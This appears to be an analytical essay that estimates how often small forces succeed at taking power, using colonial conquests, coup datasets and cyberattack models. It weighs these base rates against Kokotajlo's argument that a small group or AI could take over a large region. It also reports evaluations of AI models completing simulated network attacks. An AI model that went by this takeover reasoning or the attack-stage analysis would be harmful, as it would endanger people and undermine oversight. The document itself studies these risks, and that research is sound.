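| Narváez, 1528 | Florida | About 300 marched inland | Four survived |
| Pizarro, 1532 | Inca Empire | 168 | Won |
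| Pedro de Alvarado, 1534 | Quito | 700 | Arrived too late and lost his men to rivals |
| Jiménez de Quesada, 1536 | Highlands of Colombia | Several hundred | Won |
| De Soto, 1539 | South-east of North America | About 600 | Conquered nothing; about half survived |
| Montejo's son, 1540 | Yucatán | A few hundred | Took the north-west |

The success rate depends heavily on which of these expeditions belong in the reference class.

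| Reference class | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expeditions that reached a reigning Aztec or Inca emperor | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Expeditions aimed at the Aztec or Inca Empire | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All the American expeditions | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| The Portuguese expeditions in Asia | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| All 19 | 19 | 8 | 42% |

Kokotajlo's remark that there were few failures is true of the expeditions that faced an emperor, which had a 100% success rate. But counting only those expeditions comes close to selecting on the outcome, because it leaves out any that starved on the way. Grouping expeditions by what their leaders set out to attack avoids this problem and lowers the success rate to 40%.

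The success rate is higher when counted by place instead of by expedition. The 19 expeditions went to 12 places, and 8 of those places (67%) fell. The rate is higher because Peru and Yucatán each held out against early attempts and then lost to a later one. For the people living in Peru, the rate per place mattered more than Pizarro's odds on any one voyage.

All these numbers are uncertain. The list omits successes such as the conquest of Cuba and failures such as Ponce de León's attempt to settle Florida in 1521. The true success rate could be higher because the list deliberately includes well-known failures, although counting parties that vanished without a record would lower it. Pizarro's first two voyages were partly exploration. Weapons and Warfare describes two further Portuguese setbacks at Diu, in western India, where the governor outmanoeuvred Albuquerque's attempt to establish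 a fort in 1513 and the defenders repelled a reconnaissance in 1520. Adding those would cut the Portuguese rate from 60% to 43%.

A writer could also bias the list toward failures by drawing only on accounts such as Simon Park's history of early European exploration, which presents it as a story of disasters, according to The Spectator's *The great explorers of the past dismissed as mercenary opportunists*. The 19 attempts can support only the fairly weak conclusion that failure was common even among large and well-equipped parties.

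### Why similar forces won in some places and lost in others

The most informative failures were led by men who had already taken part in a successful conquest. Alvarado had fought under Cortés at Tenochtitlan, and he took 700 men to Quito, about four times as many as Pizarro had brought to Peru. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro at the capture of the Inca emperor. The elder Montejo had been one of Cortés's captains. All three had the weapons and experience that Kokotajlo thinks explain the successful conquests, so those advantages alone were not enough.

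Alvarado is a less clear example than de Soto, because other Spaniards stopped him. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, describes how Alvarado led a disastrous march through the snow of the Andes, only to discover that Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro had already founded a Spanish city of Quito. Almost all of Alvarado's men then went over to his rivals, who promised him a large sum to leave and paid little of it. Alvarado failed, but the Incas still lost Quito, which fits Kokotajlo's point that invaders can quarrel among themselves and still win as a group.

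De Soto's target had no emperor to capture, which may have mattered a great deal. Vergara and Quiroz explain that the Inca state had organised most people in the central Andes to meet its demands, so an invader who controlled the top could use the rest. Farther south, in Chile, the Mapuche lived in small self-contained towns whose peacetime chiefs had limited authority, so capturing one chief did not give the Spaniards control of the others. The Spaniards fought the Mapuche for generations, and by 1640 the Mapuche clearly controlled their own territory.

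Centralised rule did not always help the attacker, though. China was highly centralised, and its fleet crushed Martim Afonso de Melo's ships in 1522. De Jesus notes that the Chinese had captured Portuguese guns, copied them with some success, and used the copies in that battle. A strong central government could raise a navy, but it was a weakness when a small party could get close enough to capture the ruler and officials kept obeying him as a hostage.

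The attackers also needed people who wanted the ruler gone. Dyck, reviewing eight recent histories, thinks scholars have spent centuries asking a misleading question about how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. The newer histories describe alliances in which each group had its own reasons to fight. Stefan Rinke, for instance, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which the Tlaxcalans and others found the Spaniards useful and joined them. In Guatemala, Tlaxcalans and other Nahuatl speakers far outnumbered the Spaniards on the invading side. Cortés's victory is therefore evidence of what an outsider can do when he can recruit from a large, resentful population.

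Chroniclers also exaggerated the odds, which makes the achievements of small forces look much greater than they were. Some wrote that as few as 100 Portuguese defended Cochin, in southern India, against 80,000 attackers in 1504. De Jesus estimates that there were at most 5,000 attackers, against about 130 Portuguese and a small local army. That lowers the ratio from 800 to 1 to less than 40 to 1, even without counting the local troops.

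In Asia, the Portuguese depended on their ships. Their guns and fast vessels gave them an advantage at sea and in attacks on ports, but much less of one on land. At Aden, according to a letter in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, rotten ladders collapsed under the men climbing them. The writer thought taking the city would require many more ladders, battering rams and shields. In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men near Broach to face around 5,000 soldiers of the Sultan of Gujarat. The Gujaratis retreated to lure the Portuguese away from their boats, and Castro called off the pursuit when he realised this. The sultan's men would not fight near the river, so there was no battle.

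Defenders also learned. De Jesus finds that the Portuguese lost much of their early superiority after the first decades of the century, as Asian states developed their own firepower. Kokotajlo made a similar concession about Mexico. He thought the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés, and many larger invasions after him, if they had been able to watch the Spaniards for twenty years beforehand.

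The 60% success rate in Asia also reflects selection into attempting. Actors start only when they expect good odds, so recorded attempts are not typical of everyone who wished to act. Albuquerque attacked ports that he thought he could take, and no Portuguese commander tried to conquer the whole of Gujarat or China. A list of battles also omits the empires that Europeans chose not to fight. *Myths of military revolution*, an article by the political scientist Jason Sharman, explains European expansion before the Industrial Revolution mainly by local allies and by deference to powerful non-Western states. According to HistoryNet, Europeans in West Africa held their coastal strongholds with the consent of local rulers and paid them substantial rents.

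### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, made the main objection to Kokotajlo's essay. He argued that smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases brought down the American empires, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. According to a source he cited, between 60% and 90% of the Incas had died, and the survivors had been through an extreme civil war. The Spanish victory under those conditions is poor evidence of what small forces can do in general.

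Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He also replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Even if an enemy 10,000 times the size of the invading force lost 90% of its population, he argued, it would still be 1,000 times the invaders' size, and defeating it would still be astonishing.

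That last reply assumes that an empire's power falls in proportion to its population. Barnett thought that a society that loses 90% of its people more or less stops functioning, because its chain of command breaks down, many survivors are ill, disabled or nursing relatives, and people can no longer tend their crops. Another commenter put the loss of power at 99.9% or more. The invader would then face odds of 10 to 1, and local allies could easily make up the difference. Both men were guessing, and Kokotajlo also thought that the death toll by the time of the conquests was nearer 50%.

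In Mexico, Cortés took the emperor hostage and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived, so he could make substantial gains without it. But the Aztecs had also driven him out of their capital by then, and his lasting victory came after the epidemic. This one case therefore can't show whether he would have won without smallpox. In Peru, the epidemic came first, and Kokotajlo accepted that it had helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

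Albuquerque is the strongest counterexample to the disease explanation, but Barnett pointed out that he mostly took trading ports. According to StrategyPage's review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, disease was more decisive than military superiority in the Americas. Some of the historians whom Dyck reviews play down both disease and technology and put more weight on alliances. Another commenter suggested Robert Clive, who might suit Kokotajlo's argument better, although the commenter chose him because he won. Clive won Bengal for the East India Company at Plassey in 1757 after persuading an enemy commander to change sides, and no epidemic on the American scale had struck Bengal.

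Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it seemed. Barnett said he completely agreed that small groups with little military advantage can still take over large areas. But he denied that a small advantage is often enough by itself, and worried that Kokotajlo's essay gave that impression.

### Kokotajlo's later reading

Kokotajlo had based the essay on Wikipedia articles. Before reading further, he published a list of predictions about what he would find, with a probability for most of them, and later reported the results. He had put an 80% probability on concluding that Cortés had a better than 10% chance of success without the disease. After reading, he was sure of this and thought the chance might be above 50%.

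Other results were more mixed. He had been 65% confident that he would find the Aztecs at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but he judged the evidence unclear. Aztec intelligence-gathering was much better than he expected. He had ranked steel armour as the most important technology but moved horses to the top. He also added the small warships that the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan, which he thought might have been necessary for victory. He was right that Pizarro had studied Cortés's methods, since the two men had met beforehand, and that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

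Publishing the predictions first made it harder for him to read the evidence in his own favour, but he graded them himself, and a commenter complained that the criteria were vague. He also relied on old histories of Mexico and Peru, written by William Prescott in the 1840s. Dyck identifies Prescott as a main source of the tradition in which brave and technologically advanced Europeans are the chief actors and Indigenous peoples play secondary roles. Prescott is therefore likely to overstate how much the Spaniards owed to their own cunning.

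The larger problem is that all the predictions were about Cortés and Pizarro, so they could improve Kokotajlo's account of why those two won but not his estimate of how often such men lost. One commenter raised this problem, recommending Sharman's book and Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and telling him to look at where the Europeans had failed as well as succeeded. The commenter's examples were the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs and harder to conquer, and Japan and China, where the Portuguese achieved very little.

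Kokotajlo agreed with most of the commenter's specific claims, but he defended the word "conquest". Full Spanish control took much longer than a few years, but he thought what mattered for AI was how long the victims could still have thrown the invaders out. That is a reasonable way to define success, and it would apply equally to Guatemala and Yucatán. He did not go on to count the failures. After reading three history books, he withdrew the caveat about chaos and disruption and wrote that his original claims were correct.

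One of those claims holds up. Kokotajlo wrote that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, and Cortés and Pizarro show this for a region, though not for the whole world. They also show that a conqueror who can recruit among the enemy's subjects doesn't need to start with more power than the enemy. That is a fair answer to people who think a takeover would require godlike abilities.

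In the argument with Barnett he went further, writing that a small group can sometimes "reliably" take over a large region. More than half of the 19 expeditions failed, so they don't support the word "reliably". He also suggests in the essay that people need only imagine an AI with about the same advantage in cunning and experience over its enemies as the three conquerors had over theirs. De Soto had much the same advantages over the peoples he attacked, but he died beside the Mississippi in 1542 without conquering any of them.

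## How often do coup attempts fail?

The list of 19 expeditions was short and leaned towards famous disasters. Coup attempts offer a much larger sample, with hundreds since the Second World War. They usually happen in capital cities, where reporters can see them, and when one fails, the government survives to announce it. Several teams of political scientists have tried to list every attempt, successful or not.

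Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded (49.7%) and 230 failed. They define an attempt as an open and illegal effort by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the country's leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. For example, the Soviet plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 count as having failed.

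Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists of coups. According to their codebook, three of these, by Banks, Janowitz and O'Kane, recorded no failed coups, so anyone who relied on those three alone would have found a success rate of 100%. Powell and Thyne also included civilian plotters, because members of a government often start a coup alone and the army then decides whether it works. A list of purely military coups would miss attempts that the army refused to join, such as the one by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, in 1962.

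The headline rate counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, so plotters who want to rule for years succeed less often than it suggests. Plotters in Sierra Leone overthrew the elected president in 1997, but West African states restored him nine months later. Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and lost it to another coup that September.

By October 2023 the list had grown to 492 attempts and 245 successes (49.8%), according to VOA's *Coups in Africa*. In the latest update, on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger. Soldiers had clashed for several hours in the capital with forces loyal to the ruling junta, but the junta kept control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne also warned that larger updates in the following weeks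 would bring "substantial revisions".

A count of coup "attempts" can include only the failed ones. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) uses the same data to give Africa's total through 2025 as "112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups". The 112 are almost certainly failures, because VOA had already reported 111 failures and 109 successes in Africa by October 2023. The success rate is then 111 in 223, or just under 50%, rather than the 111 in 112 that a literal reading would give.

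### Do other counts agree?

In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) introduced the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers military coups from 1950 to 2017. They checked Powell and Thyne's events against news reports and other sources, dropped 34 and added 37. They counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for at least ten days. Their rate was 48%.

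They compared their totals with those of other researchers, including the political scientists Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin. They also used an older version of the *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, and the list described in the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015).

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
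| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Cline Center (military coups only) | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |

Recorded failures do not greatly outnumber successes in any of these lists. Even the last row has only about three failures for every two successes. This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent counts would provide, because the teams borrowed from one another. For example, Albrecht and colleagues began with Powell and Thyne's events, and the Center for Systemic Peace added cases from the same source in 2011.

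Some failures must be missing from the lists of coup attempts. Powell and Thyne could find no evidence for 171 of the coups alleged in earlier lists. If all of them were real attempts that failed, Powell and Thyne's success rate would drop from 50% to 36%. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) also has a short section of failed attempts that Powell and Thyne had not identified. But for the true rate to be as low as 10%, the 2023 list of 492 attempts would have to be missing nearly 2,000 failures, and so many open attempts to remove a national leader are unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

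So a writer who cites a successful coup is not hiding dozens of failed ones behind it, provided that only open attempts count.

### What happens when conspiracies count

The current version of the Cline Center's list, 2.2.2, covers 1945 to early 2026. It contains 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The Cline Center has also called the last group "thwarted conspiracies", meaning plots that the authorities stopped before the plotters acted. Its definition of a coup is broader than Powell and Thyne's and includes coups by rebels and by leaders who seize extra powers for themselves, which helps explain why it lists almost twice as many successes.

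Without the conspiracies, 472 of 880 attempts succeeded, or 54%. With them, the rate is 472 in 1,161, or 41%.

Plotters who acted openly won 54% of the time, while 41% of all known plots ended in a seizure of power. The 41% figure is closer to the right one for judging how dangerous a group with a plan is, because a group that the police arrest a week before the planned date has failed too.

Conspiracies are much harder to count than open attempts, which is why Powell and Thyne left them out. Large news organisations often miss them, and governments have reasons to invent them. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can know whether they would have gone through with it. Invented plots make the 41% figure too low, while plots that were abandoned without being discovered make it too high. The second error is probably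 larger, since many people must talk about a coup and never go further, but nobody has counted these cases.

Counting plots as failures lowers the success rate more in lists where plots make up a larger share. *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (McGowan 2003) lists 80 successes, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa. The success rate is 43% without the plots and 24% with them. *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004* lists 44 successes, 43 failures and at least 82 plots, so including the plots cuts the rate from 51% to at most 26%.

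Successful coups are also easier to find, so later searches tend to uncover failures. Version 2.1.3 of the Cline Center's coup dataset, which ran to the end of 2023, had 1,000 events. Version 2.2.2 has a net 161 more, made up of 29 successes, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies. The success rate fell from 56% to 54% excluding conspiracies, and from 44% to 41% including them.

Better searching is only part of the reason. Some of the new events happened after 2023, and the Cline Center took 66 from the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Many of those did not meet Powell and Thyne's definition, so adding them partly reflects a looser definition.

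### Who attempts a coup

Even a complete list of failed coups would leave out everyone who wanted power but never tried to take it. This is selection into attempting, which also affected the Portuguese success rate in Asia. It differs from survivorship bias because it excludes people before there is any outcome to record.

Part of the filter is position, because Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup only if the plotters already belong to the state. They excluded 153 alleged coups that were really rebel or insurgent fighting, 43 that were popular protests, and 18 that were the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. Their data therefore omit both the successes and the failures of people with no post in the government or the armed forces.

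Position matters a lot even among soldiers. Albrecht and colleagues separate elite officers, who are part of the political leadership, from combat officers, who are not. Elite officers include defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas. Rank alone doesn't determine which group an officer belongs to. Gamal Abdel Nasser, a colonel, led the Egyptian coup of 1952 as a political outsider and another in 1954 as a member of the junta.

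The overall success rate was 48%, but elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. Combat officers are insiders compared with most people, so an ordinary civilian would presumably do worse than 29%, though these data can't show how much worse.

The rest of the filter is the plotters' own judgment. Failure can mean prison, exile or death, so a sensible plotter compares the possible gain with the possible loss. If success is worth B, failure costs C and the chance of success is p, acting is worthwhile only when

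p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). Plotters with as much to lose as to gain should act only if they think their chance is above 50%. If failure would cost them three times what success would bring, they should wait for 75%.

These are minimum chances, so the average among those who act should be higher. If most plotters needed at least a 50% chance of success and judged their odds correctly, well over half of coups would succeed. The actual rate of about half suggests that some plotters are overconfident, or that some have less to lose by acting. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. An officer who expects to lose everything by waiting may reasonably accept poor odds.

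An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 groups would like to take power. Of these, 700 have a 2% chance of success, 200 have a 20% chance and 100 have a 60% chance. All 100 of the strongest groups attempt a coup, as do 50 overconfident groups from the middle, and the other 850 do not try. The expected result is 70 successes in 150 attempts, or 47%. If all 1,000 had tried, the expected result would have been 114 successes, or 11%. A historian with a perfect record of every attempt would get 47% and could not work out the 11% from that record.

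Real plotters do seem to be selective. Since 1950, countries have averaged only about one recorded coup attempt every 25 years. Powell told VOA that other countries have become much less tolerant of coups since the Cold War, especially since 2000, so plotters are more likely to wait until conditions at home are terrible or they think they can survive the reaction. If that is right, attempts should become rarer and more likely to succeed.

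The African figures fit this only roughly. Attempts fell from 39 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2000s and 17 in the 2010s. Over the same decades, the success rate fell from 41% to 36%, then rose to 47%. It reached 64% between 2020 and October 2023. In December 2025, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counted 11 successes and five failures in Africa since 2020, a 69% success rate. The recent rates are based on about 15 attempts. Attempts had also become more frequent, which greater caution alone would not explain.

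The 50% rate applies to people who already held a position in the state and thought the moment was right. It is therefore weak evidence of how a random outsider would fare, or a small group that hoped to use AI in place of the officers and officials it lacked.

### Differences between countries

A single global rate also obscures large differences between countries. In Powell and Thyne's data through 2023, all 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, compared with 4 of 13 in Haiti. By VOA's count, 1 of 10 attempts failed in Burkina Faso and 12 of 18 failed in Sudan.

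Some of the difference between Haiti and Venezuela is chance. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, a country with 13 attempts would see nine or more successes 13% of the time, so Haiti's record is not very surprising. Thirteen failures would happen only once in about 8,000 cases, so Venezuela's true success rate was almost certainly below 50%. However, its count of zero successes depends on how researchers classify events. In January 1958 the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled during a popular uprising that parts of the armed forces had joined, and a looser definition might count that as a successful coup.

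Differences between regions are much smaller, and the plotters' position seems to explain most of them. The expected successes in the table are the number each region would have had if success depended only on which kind of officer led the attempt. Each figure is the region's number of attempts by elite officers times their worldwide success rate of 76.4%, plus its number of attempts by combat officers times their rate of 29%. The counts of attempts come from Albrecht and colleagues.

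| Region | Attempts | Share by combat officers | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 66% | 82 | 83 |
| Americas | 142 | 58% | 70 | 71 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 62% | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 45% | 34 | 35 |
| Europe | 15 | 60% | 7 | 4 |

The fit is very close everywhere except Europe, which had few attempts. Coups succeeded more often in Asia (56%) than in sub-Saharan Africa (46%), about as expected given that a larger share of Asian attempts came from the top. The base rate for a particular plot therefore depends first on who the plotters are. The global figure of about 50% would be far too low for a defence minister and too high for junior officers with no political role.

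Position does not fully explain Venezuela's 13 failed attempts. If combat officers had led all of them, with a 29% chance of success each time, the chance of every one failing would still have been only about 1%. Venezuela is an extreme case among more than a dozen countries with at least ten attempts, so bad luck may account for part of its record. Neither zero nor 50% would be a sensible estimate of a fourteenth attempt's chance of success there. With a true success rate of 20%, 13 straight failures would happen about one time in 18.

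## How can failed hacks be counted?

Researchers can count coups because an open attempt to seize power is public and usually has a clear result within days. Hacking has no comparable event to count. A criminal gang might scan thousands of companies for outdated software, attack a few hundred, get into about a hundred and collect a ransom from three or four. A researcher could count each scan, each attack or the gang's whole year as one attempt, and could define success as getting into a company's network or as getting paid.

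Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had to settle these questions in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* before they could estimate how much AI helps attackers. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and published one baseline model in full. It describes a gang of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, locks their files and demands money. An attempt begins when the gang tries to exploit a flaw it has already found in a company's internet-facing systems. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, one gang makes about 200 attempts a year and steals and locks the data in 6.4% of them.

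Their figures also support very different success rates:

| What counts as an attempt | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on a company with a known flaw | Getting in | 60% |
| One attack on a company with a known flaw | Stealing and locking the data | 6.4% |
| One attack on a company with a known flaw | Getting paid | 1.9% |
| One gang's year of 200 attacks | Getting paid at least once | 98% |
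| Any of the 493 million "ransomware attempts" reported for 2022 | A successful attack | About 0.002% |

The 98% figure depends on the assumption that the result of one attack doesn't affect the next. For the last row, Murray and colleagues calculated that about 3,000 criminals would each have had to make 160,000 attempts a year, or roughly 500 a day, for a handful of successes. They suspect that counts this large include every fraudulent email, and perhaps every scan.

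Such gangs therefore nearly always fail or nearly always succeed, depending on what counts as an attempt. Either rate can be useful, but only alongside a count of attempts in the same unit. Multiplying 160,000 attempts a year by the 6.4% success rate, which uses a different unit, would wrongly suggest that each criminal carries out more than 10,000 successful attacks a year.

Counts from the victims' side vary just as much. Murray and colleagues cite a security company's figure of 1,925 attacks per organisation per week in early 2025, or about 100,000 a year. They also cite a UK government survey in which only 43% of businesses had noticed any breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Both figures may be accurate if the company counted everything its software blocked and the survey counted what managers knew about.

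The choice of unit can also hide some failures. Murray and colleagues distinguish an attack, which has one target, from a campaign, which may have thousands. In some of their models, including the ransomware one, they give the preparatory stages of a campaign a 100% chance of success, because a gang that cannot find a target or obtain the tools never starts an attack. These failures reduce the number of attempts but don't change the success rate. This is another case of selection into attempting, since the 6.4% excludes these gangs.

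### Blocked attempts and undiscovered intrusions

Even when researchers agree on a unit, many attempts are missing from the record. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Companies also have little reason to announce the attacks they block. Leaving out blocked attempts creates survivorship bias, making hacking look easier than it is.

Successful hacks can be missing from the record too. Successful coups hardly ever are, because a new ruler has to appear in public. A company knows when criminals have locked its files, because they send a demand, but a spy who copies missile designs hopes nobody will ever find out. Victims can report only the intrusions they detect, and some keep those quiet to protect their reputations. Known cases of espionage therefore tend to be ones where somebody made a mistake, and leaving out the others makes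 hacking look harder than it is.

The net effect depends on which results are more likely to enter the record:

recorded odds of success = true odds × (share of successes recorded / share of failures recorded)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed. If half of the successes and a tenth of the failures are recorded, the record will contain 50 successes and 90 failures, a success rate of 36%. If only a twentieth of the successes are recorded, it will contain 5 successes and 90 failures, a rate of 5%. The true rate is 10% in both cases. Correcting a real record would require knowing both shares, but nobody can directly count undiscovered intrusions.

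Financial losses give a rough idea of how much cybercrime goes unreported. According to Anterola and colleagues, people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, while a 2026 estimate put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound. The larger figure is global and includes spending on defence, so unreported crime explains only part of the gap.

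Some intrusions also have no final result yet. In two of the scenarios that Murray and colleagues model, a state's hackers get into an electricity company and wait for a crisis before cutting the power. They have already succeeded if success means entry, but the attempt is still in progress if it means a blackout. A researcher who counts that attempt as a failure may have to change the figure years later.

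Because data on failures are scarce, Murray and colleagues could not find out how many attacks a gang launches, so they estimated the number for their model in three ways. They got 150 a year from the gang's working hours and 400 from the income it would need to stay motivated. For the third estimate, they put known successes at three or four per person per year, or about 35 for a gang of ten, and assumed that 10% of attacks succeed, which gave 350. They settled on 200. The estimate of 350 can't be used to check the success rate, because it was calculated from an assumed one.

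The number of successes is also uncertain. The estimate is based partly on figures from LockBit, a criminal service that rented out software for locking files. Its roughly 190 customers attacked more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per customer per year. Murray and colleagues treat this as one person's output, although elsewhere in the model they treat a customer as a whole gang. If LockBit's customers were gangs of ten, this and similar figures would mean three to six successes per gang each year. With 200 attempts, the success rate would be 1.5% to 3% instead of 6.4%.

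### Multiplying the stages of an attack

Researchers who lack records of whole attacks can estimate the stages separately and multiply them:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(last stage | all earlier stages)

If an attack has six stages, each with an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 26% of the time. Estimating each stage separately lets researchers use evidence about parts of an attack, such as how often backups fail or how many victims pay.

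The table shows the baseline stages for the ransomware gang, leaving out the preparation.

| Stage | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | Attacks still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Running its own programs | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
| Finding the important systems and data | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
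| Collecting the data | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Keeping contact with its programs | 90% | 80–100% | 9% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 8% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 15–50% | 1.9% |

The gang has at least an even chance of succeeding at each stage before payment, yet it completes only 6.4% of its attacks. Skill at one stage therefore helps less than it might seem to. A hacker who could get into any company with a known flaw would raise that rate only to 10.7%. Stories about brilliant break-ins tend to leave out the later stages, yet about 70% of the attacks in which the gang gains administrator rights fail before it has locked the files.

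Small errors in the estimates also multiply. The gang would complete about 0.1% of its attacks if every stage before payment were at the low end of its range, and 43% if every stage were at the high end. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true rate is unlikely to be near either extreme. But the errors may not cancel out if the shortage of data on failures has pushed every estimate the same way.

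Alternative routes raise the chance of success. If two independent methods could each get an attacker through a stage, and the attacker can try both, the chance of getting through is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the chances for each method. Two methods that each work 80% of the time give 96%. If all six stages in the earlier example had a second route like this, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 26% to 78%. The gain is smaller if one defence blocks both routes. Murray and colleagues also allow for cases in which an attacker can try only one method, where a second route helps only if it is the better choice.

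The probability for each stage must also be estimated only for attacks that got through the earlier stages. Suppose that half of all companies are so badly defended that every stage always works, while at the rest each stage works 60% of the time. The average for each stage is 80%, and multiplying that across six stages gives a 26% chance of success. The correct answer is 52%, because attacks on badly defended companies never fail and so make up a growing share of the attacks that remain. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume that the previous stage had succeeded, which deals with this in principle, although probabilities of this kind are hard to judge.

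### What experts expected AI to change

The nine scenarios cover five levels of attacker, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 and a few days to work. Above that are small criminal groups with about $10,000, professional gangs with about $1 million, leading state institutions, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

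To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each expert considered AI systems that could solve progressively harder hacking problems. For each part of the model, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

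The simulated experts also gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The table gives the most likely value for each quantity, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves all the test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Attacks completed | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |

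The 1.6% is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whereas the gang's 6.4% baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI would make the gang less successful. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, 2025 AI raised the chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were data theft by small criminal groups and espionage by top state hackers.

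The number of attacks also generally rose, most for amateur email fraud and data theft by small groups. It fell for top state hackers, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these hackers. Murray and colleagues think the fall was also partly an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline.

The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm from ransomware than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The humans also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities, though this may be because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers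 for decisions. Their model also leaves out improvements in defences, and the AI systems they call the best are now more than a year old.

### Controlled tests that record every failure

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. The tester decides in advance what counts as an attempt and sees how each one ends, so the tester can count blocked attempts and intrusions that would otherwise go undiscovered.

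RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested people in this way on three complete attacks, with and without help from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, whether or not they had AI. On the easiest one, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, but most effects on completion were not statistically significant. Few of these failures would have appeared in a history of real hacks.

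The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems working alone on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones, so testers can also measure how far a failed attack got. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished in ten runs but averaged 16 steps, while GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged fewer than two on a smaller computing budget. Counting only successful attacks would have shown no difference between the two models.

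The completion rates for later models come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers a harder range. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
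| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
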